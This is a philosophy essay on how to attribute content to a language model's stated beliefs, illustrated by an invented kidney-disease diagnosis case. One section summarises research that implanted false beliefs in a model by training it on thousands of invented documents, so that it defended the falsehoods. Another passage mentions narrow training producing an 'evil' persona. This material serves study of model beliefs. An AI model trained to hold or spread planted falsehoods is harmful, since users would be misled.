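# What Content to Attribute to the Stated Beliefs of a Language Model Trained on Expert Text

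## What a stated belief is and why its content is in doubt

Language models are computer systems that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. People ask them about law, tax, chemistry and illness, and the models often answer with plain assertions, such as that a contract is void, a compound is toxic, or a patient does not have chronic kidney disease. A *stated belief* is a claim that a model presents as true in its output. The term does not imply that the model holds the belief, or has any beliefs at all.

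Suppose, though, that the model does believe something when it outputs the sentence about the patient. Saying that it believes this patient does not have chronic kidney disease identifies the belief only for someone who already knows what "chronic kidney disease" means in the model's output. Doctors do not all draw the boundary of that disease in the same place. If the people who wrote the training text drew it differently from most of the profession, the same sentence could be true under one definition and false under the other.

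### How developers train a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple computing units whose connections each carry a numerical weight. Its abilities come from adjusting those weights during training, not from rules a programmer wrote. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages, pretraining and posttraining.

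In pretraining the network predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-4, a model from the company OpenAI, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", an example from an earlier primer, Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. At each position the network computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. An algorithm then shifts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. After trillions of words from websites, books and articles, the result is a "base model", which continues a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction or hold a conversation.

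Posttraining turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on example questions with suitable responses. People then rank alternative responses, and developers use the rankings to train the model to favour responses that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers also write instructions on how the model should behave, and use these in training or place them before the user's question. The people whose text, rankings and instructions go into a model make up its *training community*.

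In this procedure, no one has to tell the network what "chronic kidney disease" refers to. Pretraining also rewards the network for correctly predicting a clinician's next word, whether or not the clinician was right. It does not follow that the model has no view about patients and only predicts words. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It overlooks posttraining and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not, by itself, give a reason to think that language models have beliefs.

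### Propositions, beliefs and contents

A *proposition* is the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. "It is hot outside" and the French "Il fait chaud dehors" express the same proposition. *Belief* is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts belief with other attitudes to the same proposition: one person believes that it is hot outside, another wants it to be, and a third gives it a probability of one half. A belief need not be active, since someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

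The *content* of a belief or sentence is how the world would have to be for it to be true. The same words can have different contents. For example, "She plays football" is about soccer when said in Leeds and about American football when said in Dallas. *Content attribution* means saying which content a particular belief or statement has, for instance that the speaker in Dallas meant American football.

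*Metasemantics* is the theory of what makes words or mental states have the content they have. It covers questions such as why "football" stands for one game in Leeds and another in Dallas. Chalmers illustrates it with the plus sign. It is a semantic fact that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic explanation might be that it does so because of the way a community uses it. For mental states, he adds, nobody has anything close to a complete theory. Most of the rival theories appeal to the information a state carries, the use a system makes of it, or both. Anyone who attributes content to a language model therefore has to do it without an agreed theory.

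The dispute within metasemantics that matters most here is about *externalism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the position that contents depend constitutively on things in the external world. Suppose Maria has met Anna, who has an identical twin, and now believes that Anna is kind. A second woman, whose brain is in exactly the same state as Maria's, has met the twin instead, and her belief is about the twin. If Anna is kind and her twin is not, then Maria's belief is true and the other woman's is false, although nothing inside their heads differs. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made externalism famous with thought experiments about whole communities and their surroundings. A parallel view about language holds that what some words refer to depends partly on causes and history outside the speaker.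 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* traces this view to Saul Kripke as well as Putnam.

*Wide content* depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Only the first woman's belief has the wide content that Anna is kind. *Narrow content* depends only on the believer's internal states, so the two women share it, perhaps as something like "the woman I met, who looked like this, is kind". Jackson and Rey (1998), in *Mind and meaning*, describe narrow content as what individuals identical "from the skin in" would have in common across different environments. Whether narrow content exists is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*. A language model's counterpart to everything inside the skin is its weights and the activity that passes through them. Two models that somehow ended up with identical weights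 after training on different texts would have the same narrow contents, if models have any, and perhaps different wide ones.

### The kidney case

One medical case runs through everything that follows. The patient, the developer and the model are invented. The medical dispute behind them is real.

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres and scaled to a standard body surface area. Laboratories usually estimate it from a blood sample, and the result is called the eGFR. KDIGO (2024), an international guideline from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, defines chronic kidney disease as abnormalities of kidney structure or function that last at least three months and have implications for health. Either a GFR below 60 or a marker of kidney damage, such as the blood protein albumin in the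 urine, is enough. The threshold of 60 is the same for an adult of 30 and an adult of 80. On its web page *CKD Evaluation and Management*, KDIGO calls this guideline the current global standard. It is revising the chapter on slowing the disease and managing its complications.

Some nephrologists want the eGFR threshold for diagnosing chronic kidney disease to vary with age. One version sets it at 75 for people under 40, 60 for those aged 40 to 64, and 45 from age 65. *Age-adapted versus age-independent eGFR thresholds to diagnose CKD* (Delanaye, Vart and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on the question. Pierre Delanaye argues for age-adapted thresholds because filtration declines in healthy people from about the age of 40, so a fixed threshold classifies ordinary ageing as disease. He cites a study from Alberta that included 54,342 older adults with a lasting eGFR of 45 to 59 and normal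 urine albumin. Their five-year risk of kidney failure was at most 0.12%, and their risk of death resembled that of a comparison group with higher filtration rates. Priya Vart denies that the decline is harmless, citing five-year death rates from the same study of 8.3%, against 6.1% in the comparison group, a relative increase of 36%. The debate's two moderators would rather have doctors estimate each patient's risk than rely on any single cut-off.

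KDIGO considered lowering the threshold to 45 for older adults but kept it at 60. When laboratories estimate filtration from creatinine alone, people in the 45-to-59 band with very little albumin in their urine appear to have a fairly low risk of seven of ten complications. When the estimate also uses a second blood marker, cystatin C, this group appears to be at higher risk of all ten.

The rest of this example is hypothetical. A developer trains a medical model on text by clinicians who use the threshold of 45 for everyone over 65. Clinicians who share that practice also rate the model's answers and write its instructions. A user then enters the record of a 72-year-old woman whose eGFR has been steady at 52 for more than a year, with no other sign of kidney damage. The model outputs "this patient does not have chronic kidney disease."

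The example assumes a uniform training community to keep the candidate contents distinct. A real developer would struggle to assemble one, since any large collection of medical text contains both thresholds.

### Four candidate contents

A *candidate content* is one of the rival contents that a stated belief might have. The model's sentence has at least four.

| Candidate | What the sentence would say | Truth value |
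|---|---|---|
| A. The wider medical community's concept | For three months or more she has had neither a filtration rate below 60 nor another sign of kidney damage | False |
| B. The training community's concept | For three months or more she has had neither a filtration rate below 45, the line for people over 65, nor another sign of kidney damage | True |
| C. The experts' verdict | The experts in the training text would deny that she has chronic kidney disease | True |
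| D. The model's own concept | She falls outside the class of patients that the model's own use of the term picks out | Depends on that use |

Ordinary practice supports Candidate A. "Chronic kidney disease" is a public term with a published definition. If a medical student applied it using the wrong threshold, a teacher would say the diagnosis was false, and would not assume the student meant something private by the term that made the diagnosis true.

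The model's history supports B. Every use of the term that shaped its weights, and every rating that rewarded or discouraged an answer, came from people who put the line at 45 for a woman of this age.

Candidate C is about the experts rather than the patient. A court interpreter who says "I was at home that night" makes no claim about her own evening, and a network that learned to predict what clinicians write may likewise be reporting what they would write. B and C are easy to confuse because both are true of this patient, but when the clinicians make a mistake by their own standard, C is true and B is false. If all of them would overlook the scarring on another patient's scan, it is true that they would deny the disease but false that the patient is free of it.

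The model's own concept (D) is a candidate because training does not guarantee a faithful copy. Across thousands of patients, the model might put the line for older people at 50, or move it when the record mentions diabetes. Finding the concept that best fits such a pattern is a small instance of what philosophers call radical interpretation. The sentence about the 72-year-old is true if the line is at 50, but false, and therefore a slip, if the line is at 55. D has to allow for slips because Millière and Buckner make the capacity for error a condition on any genuine representation, and the model could never misapply a concept that every output helped equally to determine. D is also the candidate nearest to narrow content, at least if "use" means the answers that the weights dispose the model to give. A and B are wide because they depend on what people outside the model mean.

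The table assumes that the two groups of doctors mean different things by the same words, which the real dispute does not clearly support. In *Chronic Kidney Disease*, a letter to a medical journal, Rule, Jager and colleagues (2020) deny that practising nephrologists widely agree that elderly patients in the 45-to-59 band without albumin in the urine "have diseased kidneys". That sounds like a disagreement about kidneys. If both camps mean "lasting disease of the kidneys" and differ over who has it, A and B are the same content, the number 60 is a fallible test for it, and the guideline alone cannot make the model's sentence false. The phrase "with implications for health" in KDIGO's own definition gives this reading some support. However, KDIGO treats a change of threshold as a change in the definition, and Rule and colleagues also ask for a new definition. The real dispute is probably partly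 about kidneys and partly about a word. The invented case stipulates that it is about the word, with a threshold of 60 included in the wider community's concept and 45 in the training community's.

### What turns on the choice

Suppose a second doctor, who follows KDIGO, reads the same record and says the woman does have chronic kidney disease. If we attribute the wider community's concept (A) to the model, then the model is wrong, the doctor contradicts it, and a user who trusts it acquires a false belief. The mistake could matter to the woman's care, since KDIGO expects older people in this band to benefit from diagnosis and treatment.

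If the model is using the training community's concept (B), it and the doctor are both right. Their sentences conflict no more than the remarks about football in Leeds and Dallas, although the doctor and the clinicians whose text the model was trained on may still disagree about which concept medicine ought to use. But the user takes "chronic kidney disease" in its public sense, so the model's true statement leads her to believe falsely that her doctor has misread the tests. Under A the developer has an error to correct, while under B it might be enough for the model to add that it is using an age-adapted definition.

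Under C, the sentence only reports what certain experts would say, so the second doctor can accept it without changing the diagnosis. The user has mistaken a report of opinion for an assessment of the patient. Under D, nobody can say whether the model is wrong, or whether it contradicts the doctor, until someone has worked out how the model uses the term. Until then, a user can hardly protect herself, because no reference book contains the model's private concept.

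This answer would fail a test based on the KDIGO definition whether the model had made a mistake about the patient, used another definition or reported somebody else's opinion. The failing score would be a fair warning to users, but the developer could not tell from it which of these had happened.

The first step in deciding what content to attribute to a stated belief is to check whether the model holds a belief at all, and whose belief it is. The next steps are to take the public meaning of the words as a starting point, decide whose concepts count, and look for the content that best fits the model's own use of the words. The empirical work that follows consists of behavioural tests that distinguish between candidate concepts, tests that distinguish believing a claim from believing that experts make it, and studies of the model's internal activity. The last step is to say what content the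 evidence supports, and how strongly.

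## Checking that the model holds a belief at all, and whose belief it is

A sentence can be true or false without anyone believing it. A "wet paint" sign on a dry bench is false, but the sign has no beliefs. If the kidney model is like the sign, only its sentence has content to attribute, and we would need to work out what "this patient does not have chronic kidney disease" means in English, or in the English of some group of doctors. The content could not be the model's own concept (D), because the model would have no beliefs for that concept to be part of. The experts' verdict (C) would also be hard to defend, because the sentence does not mention experts.

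If the model holds a belief, the belief and the sentence it produces can have different contents. A tourist on a beach in Lisbon who mixes up two names and says "the Pacific is cold" has said something about the Pacific, but her belief is about the water at her feet. So anyone attributing content first has to know whether the sentence and the belief have the same content.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that models cannot plausibly have. Even if they are right, a user reads the output as English and acts on what it would mean in English, so its public meaning still matters to her.

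### The case against saying "believes"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan lets Alice say that both knew, just as people say a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. But he denies that BOT literally knows or believes anything, and he gives separate reasons for the language model and for the system built on it.

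He argues that the network only models which words tend to follow which. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, "little" is likely to come after "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*. Crediting the network with beliefs is therefore a category mistake. Crediting the whole product, BOT, with beliefs at least makes sense, but BOT still doesn't qualify as having them, because it cannot update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world, as Bob can by looking at a map or arguing with a friend.

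In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that it is a philosophical mistake to infer how a system earns its reward from what training rewards, as the argument about the network does. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. A network might likewise distinguish true claims from false ones because that helps it predict text.

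There is some evidence that networks pick up facts behind the text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that most theories of belief and desire require.

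Shanahan's point about evidence remains unanswered. He was writing about simple systems, and he left open whether other systems built on a language model could have beliefs. He thought talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about an image, checked them against the image, and was then trained further to stop making statements that had turned out false. The kidney model does much less. It reads a record and answers, and it cannot order another blood test, but it can change its answer when the user adds a new result. A specialist who advises by letter also knows her patients only through what others write down, and she clearly has beliefs about them. Shanahan could reply that she learned what the words mean by living among people and examining patients, which the model never did. That difference is real, but it seems to bear more on what the model's words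 mean than on whether it responds to evidence.

### Quasi-belief

Chalmers has proposed the term *quasi-belief*, which lets people go on without settling the dispute. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. For example, a model that keeps writing commands for Linux quasi-believes that the user's computer runs Linux. The term leaves open whether the model also believes this in whatever fuller sense applies to people. In the abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems that people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

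The obvious objection is that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree, and he thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers, however, requires a core of consistency in behaviour, and ELIZA's script would produce very little of it.

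The complaint matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether models have minds. It matters less for attributing content, because quasi-beliefs have content too, and someone who sides with Shanahan can ask the same questions about them. Anyone who says the kidney model is interpretable as having a belief about this patient still has to say which belief. It might be that she is free of the disease by the 45 standard, or that experts would say she is.

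### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state inside the network that functions as a belief, rather than relying on interpretable behaviour alone. They do so partly because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes do not carry over to models. An experimenter can offer a person a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, and see which she picks. A model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want to. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

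**Accuracy.** What researchers decode from the state should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, true beliefs could not help explain why the model performs well. But a test needs settled claims, and for those, truth coincides with other properties, such as acceptance by the scientific community. A probe can also be accurate on one set of sentences by accident. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes for truth that scored over 80% on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

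An accuracy test cannot include the 72-year-old woman, because the model's sentence about her is true under some of the candidate contents and false under others. It can include someone whose filtration rate has been 20 for a year, because both groups of doctors would say that he has the disease. It can also include someone with a rate of 95 and no sign of damage, since both groups would say that he does not have it.

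A model's beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they are roughly consistent, follow the rules of probability if they come in degrees, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" should accept "the dog is to the left of the cup". The same decoding method should also work on combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing any of the answers, but the test is too permissive, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

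**Uniformity.** The state should work the same way across subjects, whether the sentence is about kidneys, cities or numbers. This standard is partly for researchers' benefit, because it lets them calibrate their reading of the state on easy questions and then apply it to ones they cannot answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from one study, in which the internal pattern separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated. They say a network that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single state would represent them.

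**Use.** The model should use the internal state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking how the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone leaving the house in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was probably relying on that state.

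Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has a state that meets all four criteria. If none does, they think describing models in terms of beliefs would be of little use.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026) have since tried in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, and one of their three subjects is chronic kidney disease.

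Nine language models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a profile of a real person from a US health survey and judged whether the person had chronic kidney disease or should be screened for it. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

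For every case they asked for 16 outputs. Three were judgments of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One asked only whether to screen the patient (or, in the other domains, to take a comparable action). The remaining 12 were four choices, each put in three ways. For example, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%, or that missing a case was nine times as bad as screening a healthy person, or that a bet would win nine points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. Someone who maximises the expected score would treat all three the same way, saying yes if the probability is above 10%.

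Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number lies behind all 16 answers. Call it *z*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the patient has the disease. The model's numerical probability is a noisy report of *z*. For each yes-or-no decision,

log [P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β · log [z / (1 − z)].

Here P(yes) is the chance that the model says yes, and α and β are fitted separately for each kind of decision. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio −α/β determines the switching point, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply it switches. As an invented example, suppose the switching point is 10% and β is 3. The model then recommends screening about 10% of the time for a patient with a *z* of 0.05, and about 92% of the time for a patient with a *z* of 0.20.

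The formula's simplicity matters because a complicated enough one could encode any behaviour in a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers, but neither predicted the answers detectably better.

To test the hypothesis, they estimated *z* for new cases from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction explains. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower on both, and their decisions rose with *z* only weakly and noisily. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% of the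 above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting answers to kinds of question the formula had not been fitted on. They fitted it on two of the three ways of putting a choice and predicted answers to the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models the predictions stayed very accurate, with a score close to 1 for ranking "yes" cases above "no" cases and an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models accuracy fell well below its earlier level. Wording also affected those models' answers, and they often said yes only at a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet.

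This is strong evidence against one common argument for denying that models have minds, which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the robustness strategy. The argument is that a model's humanlike behaviour does not generalise properly, which removes a reason to credit the model with a mind. The strongest models' behaviour does generalise on these decisions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all this and still deny that *z* is a belief. They add that a belief-like pattern in a model may work by quite different means from a human belief.

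The experiment leaves entirely open which concept of the disease *z* concerns. The prompts said "chronic kidney disease (CKD)" without defining it. The sample profile, of a 70-year-old man, listed blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, daily sodium and so on, but no filtration rate. One model might estimate the chance of kidney disease by the KDIGO definition. Another might use a filtration-rate threshold of 45 for people over 65, which would tend to give a lower probability for a 70-year-old. A third might estimate how likely a doctor would be to make the diagnosis. Each would base its answers on a single number, so its bets, screening decisions and reported probabilities could all be perfectly consistent.

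### Facts that researchers implanted

Consistent answers might still be shallow, as when a student answers consistently from a crib sheet he does not believe. One way to study depth is to put a belief into a model and see how widely it affects the model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with 24 false claims, most of them in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

For each claim, they described a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. A language model turned each description into thousands of invented documents, such as textbooks, news reports and academic papers. They then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the false claim in a model's instructions and using a "mechanistic" method to edit particular weights.

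The researchers measured the depth of a belief in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) should set that temperature when writing code for a smart oven and take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. *Robustness* is whether the belief survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third measure was whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for things it had learned in the ordinary way.

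Stating the false claim in the model's instructions affected its behaviour on other tasks too, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. Editing the model's weights worked badly throughout, and training it on invented documents worked best. Models trained this way often defended the false claim and used details from the documents to try to convince their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. A different model, trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

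Plausible claims held up best, including false accounts of recent events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league. Technical falsehoods that sound right, such as a wrong explanation of why Roman concrete repairs itself, also survived most challenges, though a demanding enough probe could distinguish them from facts the model had learned normally. Claims that contradict basic science held up poorly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. I doubt there is a single answer to what that model believed about gravity.

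The experiment is encouraging for the kidney case because it shows that training on documents can produce something deeper than repetition. The invented developer uses a similar method, though with real documents and sincere clinicians. But the experiment implanted claims about cakes and gravity, and nobody supposes that the training changed what "cake" means. Training on text that uses a threshold of 45 might give the model a new belief about the disease, or it might give the phrase "chronic kidney disease" a new meaning in the model's output. Either way, the model would apply the threshold in related tasks and keep to it when challenged, so a belief that counts as deep by these measures could still have any of the candidate contents.

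### The model, the persona or the conversation

A belief has to belong to something. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys what that might be for a language model, and the options differ more than one might expect.

The simplest candidate for the holder of the belief is the trained model, meaning the network with its weights. Chalmers reportedly rejects this answer because a model in this sense is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view for a different reason. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and they agree that no single set of them predicts everything a model does.

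Hardware is no better a candidate for the holder of the belief. A data centre in New York may process one message and a data centre in Texas the next, while each machine handles many conversations at once. This suggests that the belief belongs to the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whichever machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an online essay about Chalmers's view, compares the virtual instance to a shopping cart on Amazon, which persists and works reliably although no single machine contains it.

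Chalmers goes one step further and attributes the belief to the *thread*. A service may switch models partway through a conversation, for instance to handle a harder question. There are then two believers on the virtual instance view, but only one on the thread view, which continues because each model takes over the conversation from the last. Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights persist through a conversation, and that these are too little to make a single believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because at each new token the network uses internal results stored for all the earlier ones. They take this to favour the virtual instance over the thread.

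The last option is a *persona*, the character that a model presents, such as a helpful assistant. Keeling and Street (2026) ask whether such characters have their own beliefs or are only projections in the user's mind, as Birch holds. Beckmann and Butlin take personas seriously because they have a basis inside the network. Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can give it a broadly "evil" character that appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin think that neither a persona confined to one conversation nor one that a model adopts repeatedly can be easily dismissed.

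Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on how much the choice matters. They had two of their models reason about each of 30 cases in five separate attempts, and asked for a probability five times after each attempt, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which attempt they followed. In a further test, answers from one attempt helped to predict answers from another, but usually less well than answers from the same attempt did. So much of what a model believes stays the same across conversations, and the rest depends on how each conversation has gone.

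The content of a belief also depends on who or what holds it. Suppose a user pastes in the KDIGO definition, asks the model to follow it, and then enters the record of the 72-year-old. The model still answers that she does not have chronic kidney disease. If the belief belongs to this conversation, the concept in it is most plausibly the one the user has just supplied, and the belief is false. If the belief belongs to the trained model, a single instruction counts for little against a whole training history in which the threshold was 45, and the belief is arguably true by the training community's standard.

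The difference is sharper if the conversation begins with a model trained on one threshold and continues with a model trained on the other. On the virtual instance view, there are then two believers, who may mean different things by the same phrase, whereas on the thread view there is one believer, who learned the phrase from two communities that disagree.

A persona can also affect which content to attribute. If the developer's instructions describe an assistant that follows international guidelines, that character arguably intends the KDIGO definition even where the weights lead it to apply the other one. The sentence about the patient is then a mistake by the character's own standard.

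It seems best to attribute the belief to the conversation by default, because the conversation produced the answer and is what a user can question. When the same answer recurs in fresh conversations, it is harmless to say that "the model" believes it.

### Running the check on the kidney model

In the original case, the user enters only the record, without giving a definition or asking the model to play a part. To test whether the answer reflects a belief, a developer could ask the model how likely the patient is to have chronic kidney disease and whether the letter to her family doctor should list it. The developer could also offer the model a bet that wins 19 points if she has the disease and loses one if she does not. Suppose the model gives a probability of 3%, leaves the disease off the letter and declines the bet, which is worth taking only if the probability is above 5%. Suppose it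 also relies on the same judgment when nobody mentions the disease, for example when estimating how many patients at her clinic need a kidney specialist.

Testing robustness takes more care here than it did with cakes. If the model changes its answer when shown the KDIGO definition, its belief may have been shallow, or it may have held the belief firmly and reasonably switched to the other meaning of the phrase. The developer would do better to dispute something that both groups of doctors treat as a matter of fact, for example by suggesting without evidence that the laboratory mixed up the samples.

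If the model passes, it has at least a quasi-belief about this patient, and any of the four candidates could still be its content. If the answers contradict one another whenever the wording changes, the developer should stop talking about what the model believes and ask only what its sentence means.

The developer should also enter the same record in, say, 20 fresh conversations. If the model gives the same answer in all 20, it makes little difference whether we attribute the belief to the conversation or to the model in its usual role as an assistant. If it answers in eight that she does have the disease, "the model believes she does not" is wrong as a general claim, though each of the other 12 conversations may still contain that belief.

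## Reading the content from the public meaning of the words

Suppose the kidney model passes the check and has at least a quasi-belief about the 72-year-old woman. The quickest way to find its content is to read the sentence the model wrote. The model writes in English, so by default its words have their usual English meanings, and "chronic kidney disease" means what it would mean in a doctor's referral letter. Most people who use language models rely on this default without noticing.

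This reading still needs a defence, because marks can look like English without being English. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Luke has made a false claim, since Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants have claimed nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the text message.

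### How Luke refers to Peano

Unlike the ants, Luke knows something about Peano. To make this difference as small as they can, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that all Luke has ever read about Peano is a one-sentence article claiming that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is therefore false of Peano and true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be a true statement about Gödel, but it is plainly a false statement about Peano.

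Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person can refer to something without having met it, being able to recognise it, or believing anything true and substantial about it.
2. What makes a word refer is its *natural history*, the chain of causes connecting a speech community's use of the word to the thing itself.
3. The text used to train a language model consists of words with such histories, whether or not the model has any access to them.
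4. A language model belongs to the speech community closely enough for its own uses to continue those histories.
5. So the model's words refer.

Luke supports the first step. For the second, Mandelkern and Linzen use Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet identical to ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, apparently because each planet's history involved a different liquid. (Putnam also thought experts help fix reference, which bears on whose concepts count.) The third step answers the common complaint that models receive only the shapes of words. That is true, but the shapes come from people who were using them to refer.

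The fourth step is the weak one, and Mandelkern and Linzen say that they have no decisive argument for it. In its favour, models converse roughly as other members of the community do. If members must also draw the usual inferences from a word, for instance that an elm is a tree, this should not exclude language models, since they learn connections between words better than anything else. A more serious objection is that a speaker must intend her word to refer. If that means intending to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, Luke is a counterexample. If it means having an implicit intention, like a small child's, to use the word as others do, the requirement is plausible, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models meet it.

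They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and eventually sends one about Peano. Most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano, so isolation from the world does not rule out reference. The example gives less support to the fourth step, because Izzy is human and presumably means what he writes.

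Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion from Kripke's theory of names, in which later speakers inherit a name's reference from earlier ones. Koch argues that a model's output can inherit reference from the training text in the same way, and extends the argument to terms for natural and social kinds. The extension matters here because a disease with a threshold set by a committee is partly a natural kind and partly a social one. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch has since defended the original approach. Another critic, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's uses of a name belong to any human chain of communication, but still thinks that its outputs can be true or false.

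### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues against the second step. He holds that explaining why something is so always means explaining why it is so *rather than* something else, which requires citing a difference between the two. "Water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ because H₂O figures in the history of our word and XYZ does not. But that history alone cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since people have come across oxygen wherever they have come across water, and so both figure in the word's history.

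Among several repairs, Ostertag suggests that ordinary speakers may defer to chemists, who reserve "water" for pure samples of H₂O in their scientific work. But chemists use the word in different ways even at work. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept roughly what comes out of the tap, while one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes means something else. The repair also reintroduces the speaker's state of mind, since someone has to defer to the right chemists on the right occasions.

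Ostertag points out that Kripke's own theory required more than causal links, since anyone who picks up a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

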